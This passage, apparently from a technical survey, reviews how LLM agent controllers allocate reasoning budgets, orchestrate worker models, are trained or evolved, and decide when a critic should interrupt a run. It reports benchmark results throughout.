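De Sabbata and colleagues applied the formula to language models at an early date, with a method called RaM. They treat a chain of thought as the computation and the model's answer as the action. For a question x with correct answer y, the reward for a chain z is

R = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ · l(z).

The difference between the logarithms measures how much the chain raises the probability that model π gives to the correct answer. The chain's length in tokens is l(z), and γ is the penalty per token. In each of five rounds, the model generated four chains per question and was then fine-tuned on those with above-average rewards. Llama-3.1-8B then averaged 63.5% accuracy with 146 output tokens per question. STaR, a similar method that selects chains only by whether they reach the correct answer, averaged 61.9% with 215 tokens.

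Calculating the reward requires the correct answer, so a deployed model can't do it. Instead, the model learns during training to write less on easy questions. As *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) observes, the method improves existing reasoning without adding a metacognitive component, so RaM has no separate controller to decide how much to write.

In an agent, extra thought at one step may pay off only several steps later, for example by preventing a bad write to a calendar that would take two repairs to undo. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PORA*, measure that delayed effect directly. During training, they copy a run at a decision point and finish it twice, with a short reasoning allowance at that point in one copy and a long allowance in the other. A small controller learns to predict the difference in final quality, Q, and the share of total processing that the long allowance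 saves, G. In use, it chooses the long allowance when

Q + λG − p₁O − p₂H ≥ 0.

O increases with the share of the remaining budget that the extra reasoning would use and with the number of rounds left. H measures how far the remaining budget would fall short of what even short reasoning in every later round would require. The weight λ sets how much savings count relative to quality, and p₁ and p₂ are learned penalty rates. The penalty for thinking longer now therefore mostly reflects what later steps would lose, which describes an agent's situation better than a fixed penalty per token.

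On three tests of an agent's memory, PORA beat the best outside method by between 17 and 33 points. Most of that lead comes from the agent around the controller. The same agent scored between 71% and 79% with the short allowance at every step, while no outside method exceeded 64%. Choosing the allowance at each step scored 3.2 and 6.5 points higher than the better of always-short and always-long on two of the tests, and 2.6 points lower on the other. The reduction in token use is clearer, since on programming problems PORA solved 73.8% with about half as many tokens as always-long, which solved 73.0%.

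Models without a trained controller tend to divide a budget poorly. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models contests of six problems under one shared budget. They used each model's runs on single problems to calculate the split of the budget that would have solved the most problems. This split beat the model's own result in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. Part of that advantage comes from hindsight about what each problem needs.

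Under a tight budget, models missed problems mostly because they had used up the budget on other problems. Under a looser one, they more often stopped after partial progress. Wang and colleagues also tried simple fixed schedules with three models under a tight budget. In six of nine pairings of model and subject, at least one schedule beat the model's own choices, though no single schedule was always best.

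Agents misjudge the budget an option will need as well as its gain, so a language model asked to weigh one against the other may be wrong about both. *BAGEN* (2026) found that agents' estimates of the budget they would need were systematically optimistic and changed between the first turn and later ones.

### A controller that deliberates in stages

Dahal and colleagues nevertheless rely on a language model to make that judgment, without training it for the job. Their Meta-Reasoning Agent works in cycles of four stages, each of which starts with a fresh context:

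1. **Assess.** The controller reads the workers' new outputs and rewrites its account of the run. On reasoning problems, it labels each candidate likely correct, incomplete or fundamentally flawed. When rebuilding a program, it lists which features work, which are broken, which nobody has verified and which nobody has started, and cites a report or a code commit for each entry.
2. **Propose.** It lists possible next steps, such as a new approach, a repair or an independent check. This stage doesn't see the remaining budget, so an expensive but valuable option can still get onto the list.
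3. **Evaluate.** It compares the expected gain from each option with its cost under the remaining budget, rates the options as high, medium or low value, and recommends what to do. No other stage sees the budget.
4. **Dispatch.** It writes the workers' instructions, selects the stored outputs each worker will see, and launches the workers or ends the run.

The ratings are verbal judgments, so nothing in this cycle computes a VOC.

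The controller's account of the run is deliberately short. At cycle t it is

sₜ = Assess(x, sₜ₋₁, ΔMₜ; Mₜ),

where x is the task, sₜ₋₁ is the previous account, ΔMₜ contains the new outputs and Mₜ is everything in memory. The new outputs appear in the prompt in full. The rest of memory appears only as a list of titles and identifiers, and the controller has to request any older text it wants. On two of the benchmarks, the notes that it looked up at all were read between 4.4 and 9.8 times on average, and the worker outputs between 1.9 and 3.3 times. A detail left out of the account in one cycle has no influence later unless some stage thinks to look it up.

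Controller calls and worker calls come out of the same budget:

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − cₜ − wₜ,

where bₜ is the number of calls left at the start of a cycle, cₜ is the number the controller makes and wₜ is the number the workers make. The prompt for the Evaluate stage puts the controller's share at four calls per cycle. Checking a proof, ordering a retry and then stopping would take three cycles, which is 12 controller calls and two worker calls. The Direct Control Agent, which uses the same workers but makes each decision in one call, could do the same with three controller calls and two worker calls. With 100 calls available the difference hardly matters, but 14 calls is more than half of a budget of 25.

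In Dahal and colleagues' system, each cycle ends only after every worker in the batch has finished. The orchestrator in *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) can dispatch workers, wait or finish at each decision, and it receives reports as workers complete them, so one slow worker need not hold up the rest. A controller can also choose computations without estimating the value of each option. In *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition*, a model writes a short program that breaks up the task, using ordinary code for some parts, model calls for others, and further decomposition for parts that are still too hard.

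### Scores at different budgets

The three sets of reasoning problems are 30 olympiad proofs (IMO ProofBench-Advanced), 120 puzzles about hidden rules in colored grids (ARC-AGI-2), and 507 problems with long chains of dependent steps (LongCoT-mini). ProgramBench has 200 programs to rebuild and is scored by the share of hidden tests passed. The table gives the scores at the full allowances of 100 and 1,200 calls.

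| Model | Controller | Proofs | Grid puzzles | Long chains | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Direct | 82.7% | 77.5% | 53.5% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Staged | 91.3% | 84.2% | 62.7% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Direct | 93.3% | 75.8% | 64.7% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Staged | 94.6% | 79.2% | 65.1% | 71.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Direct | 78.0% | 77.5% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | Staged | 80.2% | 80.0% | 66.5% | 67.2% |

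On ProgramBench, the staged controller also beat two commercial coding agents. Codex scored 58.0% with GPT-5.5, and Claude Code scored 65.5% with Opus 4.8.

Several of the gains are small. Opus 4.8 gained 2.2 points on the proofs, which is less than the marks for one complete proof, and 2.5 points on the grid puzzles, which is three puzzles. All 12 gains are positive, which is more persuasive than any single gain, although the pairings share problems and models and so aren't independent.

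The staged controller benefited more than direct control from larger budgets. As the budget on ProgramBench rose from 400 calls to 1,200, the staged controller's score with GPT-5.5 rose from 64.1% to 71.5%, while direct control stayed near 64%. At 400 calls, the staged controller was slightly behind direct control with GPT-5.5 and six points behind with Opus 4.8. The calls used for deliberation probably explain only part of this deficit, since a coding worker makes many calls per assignment and the controller can use as few as four per cycle.

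The two controllers also used very different shares of a 1,200-call budget. Direct control with GPT-5.5 stopped after about 18%, or a little over 200 calls, while the staged controller used between 89% and 101%, depending on the model. It could exceed 100% because the harness checks the budget only between cycles and lets running workers finish. *Budget Boundary Effects in Test-Time Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) warns that, under the same stated budget, stopping at the cap and stopping after the current attempt can lead to different amounts of compute and different sets of candidate answers.

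The instructions may explain some of this difference in persistence. When rebuilding programs, the Evaluate stage is told to continue if one more worker would add "more than nothing", while the Direct Control Agent is told to finish when the implementation is ready. Russell and Wefald's rule requires even a small gain to outweigh the resources used to get it. The staged controller's instruction in effect ignores the calls used, which is sensible if nobody else can use them. But this makes it unclear how much of GPT-5.5's eight-point gain comes from better choices and how much from carrying on. With Opus 4.8, carrying on achieved little by itself. Direct control went from 376 calls to 768 and gained 2.6 points.

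These results support the staged design as a whole, not any one part of it. Equal call limits also don't mean equal computation, because a direct-control call late in a run may include a history of hundreds of thousands of characters, while a staged call is usually much shorter. The study draws no conclusions about tokens or running time.

In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), the orchestrated system averaged 51.5 across eight benchmarks, compared with 42.4 for a single model that revised its answer three times. Each used between 14,000 and 15,000 tokens, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the lead. But the orchestrator could choose among six different models as workers, while the revising agent had only one, so access to more models may explain part of it.

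### Finding a right answer and submitting it

A run can fail because no worker ever produced a right answer, or because the controller had one and submitted something else. Dahal and colleagues separate these failures by writing the success rate as a product:

P(submitted answer is right) = P(run contains a right answer) × P(submitted answer is right, given that the run contains one).

They call the factors coverage and selection. In the earlier proof example, they show where the imperfect check does its damage:

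| Policy | Coverage | Selection | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the first proof | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Perfect check, then retry | 72% | 100% | 72% |
| Imperfect check, then retry | 68.4% | 87.7% | 60% |

Although the imperfect check leads to more correct proofs, the controller discards enough of them to cancel the gain. A better check would fix this, but better workers would not.

Dahal and colleagues measured coverage by grading the intermediate answers on the three reasoning benchmarks. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, staged control raised coverage by 20 points on the proofs and 10 on the long chains. It raised coverage on the grid puzzles with all three models, but made almost no difference with Opus 4.8 on the long chains. Workers also built more on each other's results. On the proofs with Gemini, the number of worker outputs roughly doubled, while recorded links from one output to another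 grew about tenfold. The Direct Control Agent had the same means of passing earlier work to new workers but seldom used it.

The staged controller improved selection of the final answer less consistently. In three quarters of the runs examined on the grid puzzles and long chains, the longest chain of work ended in several candidate answers. For runs that contained a right answer, Dahal and colleagues compared the submitted answer with a random pick from those candidates. On the grid puzzles with GPT-5.5, the staged controller beat a random pick by 11 points, compared with 3 for direct control. On the long chains, the two controllers were about equal with Opus 4.8, and direct control was slightly better with Gemini.

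These uneven results are surprising, because the staged controller was often much better than the workers at telling right answers from wrong ones. Each worker ended its answer by rating its confidence as high, medium or low. For Gemini on the proofs, these ratings had an AUROC of 0.55, close to chance, while the controller's verdicts reached 0.88. The gap was smaller with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and it nearly disappeared for GPT-5.5 on the long chains. The workers rated their answers in the same response that produced them, which was also the weakest arrangement in Khullar and colleagues' tests of self-review.

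One possible explanation is that AUROC measures an easier task than selection. If AUROC is computed over answers pooled from different problems, a controller can score well by recognizing which problems are easy. To select an answer, the controller has to rank several attempts at the same problem, and the confidence harness's scores were also of little use for that.

On the long chains, the staged controller did much better than direct control in every subject except chess, where it did worse. After reading a preliminary sample of the runs, Dahal and colleagues suspect that further checking and elaboration led the agent to abandon answers that were already right. This would be the same loss as in the proof example, and it becomes more likely as first answers improve. If first answers are right 90% of the time and retries 30%, a check that catches 70% of errors lowers accuracy once it wrongly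 rejects more than about 3% of right answers.

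## Training a controller

Most of the controllers described so far follow a prompt, so one that tends to abandon correct answers will keep doing so. Training can change this, but often the only reliable training signal is whether the whole run succeeded, which depends on every module involved.

### Which module was at fault

Suppose a planner writes a good plan 80% of the time, an executor carries out a good plan correctly half the time, and a run succeeds only if both do well. Then 60% of runs fail, and in two thirds of the failures the plan was good. A method that makes every plan from a failed run less likely therefore mostly penalizes good plans. The planner can still learn to favor good plans, because half of them succeed and none of the bad ones do, but this takes many runs.

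If the planner and executor learn at the same time, a plan that failed earlier may work later, so the reward doesn't show whether the plans got better or the executor learned to work around bad ones. Erdogan and colleagues avoided this problem by training their planner and executor separately on worked examples.

Another answer is to freeze the executor and treat it as part of the environment. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), this way of training an orchestrator takes the fewest resources and is the most common in practice. Because the executor stays fixed, any change in the success rate comes from the controller or from chance. However, it is still unclear which of the controller's decisions caused the change, and the controller may learn the quirks of that one executor.

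### Steering a single reasoner

Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, trained a controller with 4 billion parameters to regulate a separate reasoning model whose weights never change. The reasoner writes its opening passage undisturbed. After that, the harness pauses it at paragraph ends, meaning wherever a blank line follows a full stop or question mark. The controller then picks one of four actions:

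- **Continue** adds nothing.
- **Fast think** adds a sentence asking for only the essential derivation, without repetition.
- **Skip think** asks for the minimum necessary reasoning and a move to the answer.
- **Stop think** states that the reasoning is sufficient and asks for a brief conclusion. The harness keeps everything written so far.

None of these messages mentions the problem itself. The small model in Meta-R1, by contrast, names specific errors and suggests corrections.

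Training uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that runs the same problem several times and compares each run's reward with the group's average. The reward is

R = 1 + 0.5 × (Lmax − L) / (Lmax − Lmin) for a right answer, and R = −1 for a wrong one.

L is the number of tokens the reasoner wrote, and Lmax and Lmin are the lengths of the longest and shortest correct runs in the group. Wen and colleagues used groups of eight, but four runs are enough to show the effect:

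| Run | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 1.50 | +0.81 |
| Right, 3,000 tokens | 1.25 | +0.56 |
| Right, 4,000 tokens | 1.00 | +0.31 |
| Wrong, any length | −1.00 | −1.69 |

The number in the last column applies to every decision the controller made in that run, so a well-timed stop and a careless skip in the same run get equal credit. Only comparison across many runs can separate them. The bonus also doesn't depend on the absolute number of tokens a run saved. Correct runs of 2,000, 2,010 and 2,020 tokens would earn the same three rewards.

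A short wrong answer earns no bonus, but the reward can still favor a riskier controller. Compare a cautious strategy that is always right and always produces the longest correct run with a quick one that produces the shortest but is wrong in a share x of cases. The cautious strategy earns 1 and the quick one earns 1.5(1 − x) − x, so the quick one does better whenever x is below 20%. Wen and colleagues also trained controllers with other reward values, and this break-even rate predicts how those turned out on MATH-500, the set of 500 math problems:

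| Right answer | Wrong answer | Largest bonus | Break-even error rate | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 14% | 90.8% | 1,921 |
| 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 17% | 88.8% | 1,739 |
| 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 20% | 88.0% | 1,644 |
| 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 85.8% | 1,553 |
| 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 33% | 82.0% | 1,284 |

Without a controller, the reasoner scored 85.2% with 2,857 tokens. Choosing the reward values amounts to choosing how much accuracy to trade for speed.

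The middle row is the default. The next table gives its results, averaged over four math and science benchmarks. One of the four differs between the DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. Only the 7B reasoner was used in training.

| Reasoner | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with controller | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3% | 59.0% | −47.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | −45.6% |
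| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | −50.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | −53.7% |

The 32B model's small loss comes from a single problem on AIME 2024, a 30-problem contest, where its score fell from 60.0% to 56.7%. Its other three scores rose by about a point or less. AIME also makes the 7B result look better than it should. With one reward setting, the 7B reasoner solved two more problems there than it did with no controller, but with each of the other four it scored lower. The accuracy gains are therefore less reliable than they look from the averages, also because Wen and colleagues took most of their baseline scores from earlier papers.

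The reductions in length are much more reliable. They appear on every benchmark and with every reasoner, even counting the controller's own output. With the controller and reasoner sharing one GPU, the two Qwen3 models also finished between 49.5% and 73.3% sooner.

Training mostly taught the controller not to intervene in the reasoner's work. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, it chose "fast think" in 87% of its decisions before training and "continue" in 77% afterward. Five much larger models, prompted but not trained for the same job, all lowered the 7B reasoner's accuracy on MATH-500, to between 71.4% and 84.6%. When the harness called the controller every 300 tokens instead of at the end of each paragraph, the output became longer on all five benchmarks tested.

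Stop think is unusual because the decision to stop is trained. The survey of orchestration traces found no system that trained an orchestrator to decide when to end a run. The systems it covered stopped after a fixed number of steps or when an outside check accepted the answer. MetaCtrl trains the decision for one reasoner, which is simpler than training it for a team with work still in progress.

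### Writing a workflow or picking a model

A controller that can call several models also has to decide which model does each subtask. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters, the Conductor, that answers questions only by writing workflows of up to five steps for other models. It outputs three lists of equal length, which give the subtasks in plain English, the worker for each, and the earlier results each worker may see. For a programming problem about counting subarrays, it had one model develop an efficient algorithm and another, which could see the first model's answer, implement it in Python.

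The seven workers (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and four open-weight options) stay fixed. Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor with GRPO on 960 problems, with a reward of 0 for a workflow the harness couldn't parse, 0.5 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one. Training ran on two GPUs but involved 51,200 trial workflows, each with up to five worker calls. A smaller Conductor, with 3 billion parameters, chose the same workers in the same proportions but scored lower. Nielsen and colleagues attribute this to the larger Conductor's better instructions.

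*TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that writes no instructions. At each turn, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters processes the conversation so far, and a small added layer converts its internal state into ten scores. Seven are for the same workers the Conductor uses, and three are for the roles of thinker, worker and verifier. The thinker plans or critiques, the worker does the task, and the verifier accepts the answer or asks for a revision. The run ends when a verifier accepts the answer or after five turns.

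Trinity has fewer than 20,000 trainable parameters, few enough for an evolutionary method. Each round creates about 32 slightly different controllers, scores each on 16 runs, and moves toward a weighted average of the best. Because each controller is scored as a whole, the method doesn't need to assign credit to individual decisions within a run. REINFORCE, a standard gradient method, does need this, and with a comparable budget it reached only 25.3% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, against 61.5% for evolution. Xu and colleagues attribute REINFORCE's low score to poor credit assignment, since each parameter has a tiny effect on a noisy yes-or-no reward. Gradient training did work for the Conductor, but it compared 64 workflows per question and started from a model that could already write instructions.

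Xu and colleagues also tried training on labels showing which model did best on each question. This reached 59.2%, but only for a single choice of model. They estimate that labelling every path through five turns and three roles would take about 87 billion model calls.

Both teams tested their controllers on the same four benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and programming, with each worker limited to 4,096 tokens and minimal reasoning. Their figures can be combined:

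| System | Average score | Output tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one call | 64.0% | 428 |
| GPT-5, five rounds of self-revision | 64.5% | 968 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one call | 67.6% | 2,068 |
| Mixture-of-Agents, a fixed pattern of eight calls | 62.1% | 11,203 |
| Trinity | 70.4% | 2,048 |
| Conductor | 72.4% | 1,820 |

The single calls had a higher limit of 20,000 tokens. Trinity and the Conductor beat Gemini with about the same number of output tokens, so longer answers alone don't explain their lead. The Conductor cost about 2.4 cents per question, half as much as Mixture-of-Agents.

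The Conductor's lead shrinks when the single models are free to reason at length. With the limits lifted, the Conductor averaged 77.3% across seven benchmarks, and GPT-5, the best single model, averaged 74.8%. On the four benchmarks in the table, the Conductor's lead over the best single model fell from 4.8 points to 1.1. So a team partly substitutes for longer reasoning by one model. It also helps by matching models to kinds of questions. Sending each of the seven benchmarks to the worker that did best on it would have averaged 75.8%. The Conductor also used about three worker calls per question, while GPT-5 used one.

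With its own limits lifted, Trinity scored 86.2% on LiveCodeBench and GPT-5 scored 83.8%, a gap of about four problems out of 175. Trinity needed several turns for that score, and with a maximum of two it scored 82.3%. On MMLU, the test of general knowledge, Trinity did no better than a majority vote among five answers from Gemini (91.56% against 91.57%).

### Fugu

Sakana AI, the company behind Trinity and the Conductor, later turned both into products. Its *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two controllers that share a pool of fixed workers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fugu is based on Trinity but drops the roles, so it only chooses a worker for each input. Fugu-Ultra is based on the Conductor and writes workflows of up to five steps.

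The company trained Fugu in two stages. It first ran every worker several times on each of a large set of questions and trained Fugu to match the results, so that workers with similar success rates get similar probabilities. It then used evolution to adjust Fugu on whole coding tasks, scoring only whether the system completed the task. The second stage matters because single questions don't reveal that some models plan well but are less reliable at editing files or reacting to errors. Fugu-Ultra was trained like the Conductor, with the same reward.

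Within a workflow, Fugu-Ultra's workers see each other's output only where the access list allows it. Without this restriction, the first worker to interact with the environment tends to set the approach for the rest. In one task, GPT-5.5 built a package server and confirmed that it was reachable. Fugu-Ultra then assigned Opus to look for risks, and Opus found that GPT-5.5's check had reached a leftover process instead of the new server.

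| Benchmark | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra | Best single worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 59.0% | 73.7% | 69.2% (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 80.2% | 82.1% | 78.2% (GPT-5.5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47.2% | 50.0% | 49.8% (Opus 4.8) |
| MRCRv2 (retrieval from long texts) | 86.6% | 93.6% | 94.8% (GPT-5.5) |

Fugu-Ultra beat the best single worker on seven of the 11 benchmarks, tied on one and lost on three. Fugu also beat the best single worker on seven, but on SWE-Bench Pro it scored ten points lower than always choosing Opus would have.

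Sakana AI says Fugu responds about as fast as a direct call to one model. Fugu-Ultra is slower, and its workers can take any number of actions in the environment during multi-turn tasks. The single-model scores mostly come from the models' own developers, so the comparisons with single models don't control for computation.

Two smaller tests come closer to doing so. In one, each system ran 123 experiments to improve a small language model, with the same computing budget per experiment. Fugu-Ultra's average error was 0.9774 and the best single model's was 0.9781, but repeated runs varied by more than this difference. In the other, the systems wrote programs to recover the reading order of classical Japanese letters, all using the same search procedure. Fugu-Ultra scored 0.776 and the best single model 0.642, measured on the same 25 pages that guided the search. Neither test equalized the number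 of model calls.

### Finer credit for orchestrators

Newer orchestrators still leave their executors frozen, but some learn from more than the final pass or fail of each run. *E³-Orch* (2026) branches a run at the orchestrator's decisions and follows the alternatives, much as Yan and colleagues did with reasoning allowances. Comparing two branches that are identical up to one decision reveals far more about that decision than comparing two unrelated runs. The reward covers task performance, cost, and whether the plan was well formed and executable.

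*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) trains an orchestrator on the reports that subagents send while they work, as well as on the final result. The orchestrator gives each subagent a subgoal, selected context, a set of tools and a budget. If a subagent reports a missing file, for example, the orchestrator has a specific fault to learn from. This signal depends on accurate reports, and a subagent may wrongly attribute its own mistake to its instructions.

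Imitation is a simpler way to train a controller. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) replaces a prompted frontier model, which had to run at every step, with a policy that learns to choose among 21 specialized agents. The policy learns from runs whose final plan passed a formal verifier, and training treats every choice in those runs as correct. A run can succeed despite unnecessary steps, so the policy may learn to take them. *AOrchestra* (2026) also imitates expert runs, and separately revises the orchestrator's prompt through trial and error to balance performance against cost.

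### Evolving the harness instead

A team can also improve a controller without training any model, by letting an AI agent rewrite the harness. *Meta-Harness* (2026) is the best-known system of this kind. According to *HERO* (2026), a coding agent reads the source code, run records and validation scores of earlier harnesses and proposes new ones. It may change the prompts, the memory, the order of model calls and how the model checks its own work. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) reports that, on a text-classification task, *Meta-Harness* found a harness that was more accurate than several standard methods and used fewer context tokens.

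*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* changes the weights and the harness together. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way did about as well as Meta-Harness on that task without an outside model to propose changes. Changing both brings back the credit problem, because a better score could come from either the weights or the harness.

The gains don't always carry over to new tasks. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) tested Meta-Harness and a similar method, Self-Harness, in 24 pairings of starting harness and benchmark. In half of the pairings, the evolved harness did worse on held-out tasks than the one it started from, by up to about ten points. A search that keeps the best-scoring candidate will sometimes keep one that was only lucky. Running more tests didn't solve this, since Self-Harness used the most runs of any method and didn't get the best results. *Better Harnesses, Smaller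 Models* (2026) identifies diagnosis as the bottleneck, because extra tests help only if the agent proposing changes has understood why runs fail. It also recommends several independent searches over one long one.

An evolved harness that holds up may still offer little that repeated attempts wouldn't. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compared harnesses before and after optimization by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It ran the optimization three times on each of three benchmarks and allowed up to 64 or 128 attempts per task. On all three benchmarks, the average gain was smaller at the largest number of attempts than at one. On the hard tasks in two of the benchmarks, no optimized harness beat the stronger alternative at any number of attempts. That alternative was a larger model on one benchmark and more reasoning effort on the other.

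Some of that shrinkage is arithmetic. If optimization raises the chance of solving a task from 10% to 30% per attempt, the gain is 20 percentage points at one attempt and about 0.1 at 64, because even the old harness would almost certainly succeed at least once in 64 attempts. The result does suggest that optimization mainly makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally. That reliability is useful because a user with 64 attempts and no good way to pick the right one can't benefit from what Dahal and colleagues call coverage, which is what pass@k measures.

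A fair baseline for a trained controller or an evolved harness needs the same models, total computation and feedback as the new system, as well as the same number of attempts. The models have to match because a team of seven models has an advantage over any one of them. Total computation includes the controller's own calls. If the new system can run tests before it submits, a baseline that uses repeated sampling should be able to run them too and choose among its attempts. The final comparison has to be on tasks that were not used to train the controller or evolve the harness.

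*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) proposes a control that helps show whether an evolved harness's gains come from a reusable design or from extra computation. In the control, the model attempts a task, revises the harness based on that attempt, and retries the same task, carrying nothing over to the next one. If an evolved harness can't outperform this control with the same amount of computation, its design has added little that is reusable.

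A comparison with plain sampling should also count the runs used in the search, averaged over the tasks the harness handles. Suppose a search takes 1,000 runs and the resulting harness handles 500 tasks with one run each. The search adds two runs per task, so plain sampling should get three attempts at each. If the harness handles 100,000 tasks, the search adds only 0.01 runs per task, and one attempt each is a fair comparison.

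## When a monitor should interrupt

Controllers, trained or not, also have to decide when to interrupt a run. They can add a warning, undo the last action, hand the task to another model or stop the run. In the date repair, an interruption after the second failed edit would prevent a third. But the same interruption a few steps later, while the executor is reading the function that drops the locale, might send it back to the parser.

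### Recovery and disruption

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, derive a condition for when interruptions help. Suppose an agent attempts N tasks without a monitor, failing F of them and completing S, and then attempts the same tasks with one. Interruptions turn C of the failures into successes (recoveries) and B of the successes into failures (disruptions). Let p = F/N be the failure rate without the monitor, r = C/F the recovery rate and d = B/S the disruption rate. The success rate then changes by

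(C − B)/N = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

This is positive when p·r > (1 − p)·d. Collecting the terms in p gives p(r + d) > d, so interrupting helps only if

p > d / (r + d).

If the agent fails on 89% of tasks (p = 0.89), and the monitor rescues 12% of failures (r = 0.12) but spoils 56% of successes (d = 0.56), then out of 100 tasks it rescues about 10.7 and spoils about 6.2, a gain of about 4.5 points. With these values of r and d, interrupting helps only when the failure rate is above 0.56 / 0.68, or about 82%. If the agent failed on only 30% of tasks, the monitor would rescue 3.6 and spoil 39.2, a loss of about 36 points.

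In practice, r and d would probably change as well, because an agent that rarely fails is usually working on easier tasks. Chance also inflates both rates. Suppose an agent solves any task 70% of the time, and its monitor never acts. On the second attempt, the agent would still appear to recover 70% of its failures and lose 30% of its successes. These changes cancel in the total but distort r and d, so a careful pilot would also include two runs of the agent without the monitor.

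### An accurate critic that did harm

To test the condition, Vasudev and colleagues fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter critic on 7,636 steps from question-answering runs, labelling each step with the run's final outcome. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks.

The harness intervened whenever the critic put the probability of failure above 0.6, up to three times per task. One version undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, while the other let the action stand and added a warning. Each version ran with raw and with recalibrated probabilities, making four variants. The benchmarks were HotPotQA (100 questions that need facts from several articles), GAIA (30 tasks for a general assistant) and ALFWorld (202 simulated household tasks). The table gives success without the critic, followed by the range over the four variants.

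| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 49.7–54.7% | 18.9% → 8.9–14.5% | 5.8% → 6.9–8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 66.7–70.3% | 34.4% → 23.3–31.1% | 14.7% → 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 34.7–38.5% | 46.7% → 12.2–16.7% | 16.1% → 15.3–16.6% |

With the raw critic and rollback, MiniMax-M2.1 lost 26 points on HotPotQA and even more on GAIA, though that benchmark has only 30 tasks. Clear gains appeared only for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, where warnings from the raw critic raised success by 2.8 points (p = 0.014). Vasudev and colleagues treat that gain as evidence that the effect is positive, not as a precise estimate of its size.

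The rates in the worked example come from a separate pilot, in which Qwen-3-8B attempted 50 ALFWorld tasks. Its success rate was 10.7% without the critic, and rollback raised it by 4.7 points, close to the formula's 4.5. On the full set of 202 tasks, rollback gained at most 2.1 points. The pilot correctly indicated that rollback would help, but with little margin. Each run of 50 tasks had only about five successes at the rate without the critic. If the true recovery rate had been 6% instead of 12%, the threshold would have been 90%, just above the pilot's failure rate.

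The formula is an accounting identity, so it fits any result once r and d are known. It can be used for prediction only when r and d come from a pilot, and Vasudev and colleagues validated that procedure only on ALFWorld. Their published counts for the other two benchmarks also conflict with the success rates, which are the safer evidence. For GLM-4.7 they list 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which would be a substantial gain, yet none of the four variants raised its success rate on either benchmark.

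All the disruptions on HotPotQA and GAIA came from interventions in the first two steps, on questions the agent would otherwise have answered immediately. For example, Qwen-3-8B was asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, and it had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf. The critic intervened, the agent started a search, which triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps before answering. On HotPotQA, the share of questions that MiniMax-M2.1 left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

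Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than how well the agent responds to a correction, and some of their evidence supports this. In one test on HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B scored 51.0% when the critic interrupted it and 49.0% when it was interrupted equally often but at random. Even a perfect predictor, which interrupted only runs that were going to fail, would have added just four to eight points.

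But MiniMax-M2.1 would have scored 68% with the perfect predictor and scored only 38% with the real critic, so false alarms caused most of the harm. A critic with an AUROC of 0.94 can still raise frequent false alarms, because AUROC measures ranking and doesn't depend on the chosen threshold. In one run of 100 HotPotQA questions, the critic interrupted Qwen-3-8B at least three times on 78 questions, although the agent solved 58 of the 100 without it. The critic therefore interrupted at least three times on at least 36 questions that the agent could solve alone.

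Forbidding early interruptions didn't work everywhere. When the harness could intervene only after the fifth step, Qwen-3-8B scored 53.0% on HotPotQA, better than with the critic's usual timing but still below 57.0%. On ALFWorld, late rollbacks lowered its success rate from 5.8% to 4.3%. Choosing the better of two finished runs avoids disruption and would have added between 7 and 11 points on HotPotQA if the choice were always right, but it takes twice the computation.

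### What happens after the alarm

The recovery rate depends on what the harness does with an interrupted run. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) kept the alarms the same and varied the harness's response. Their monitor reads a GitHub issue and the last eight steps of a coding agent's run, and it can't raise an alarm in the first 20 steps. After an alarm, the harness stops the run and starts a new one with the same model.

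One version of the restart keeps nothing from the old run. In the other, the agent starts without the old conversation but can inspect, apply or discard the old run's edits, none of which are applied at first. Wang and colleagues pass on edits instead of a written summary because they found that summaries anchored the new run to the old run's faulty reasoning.

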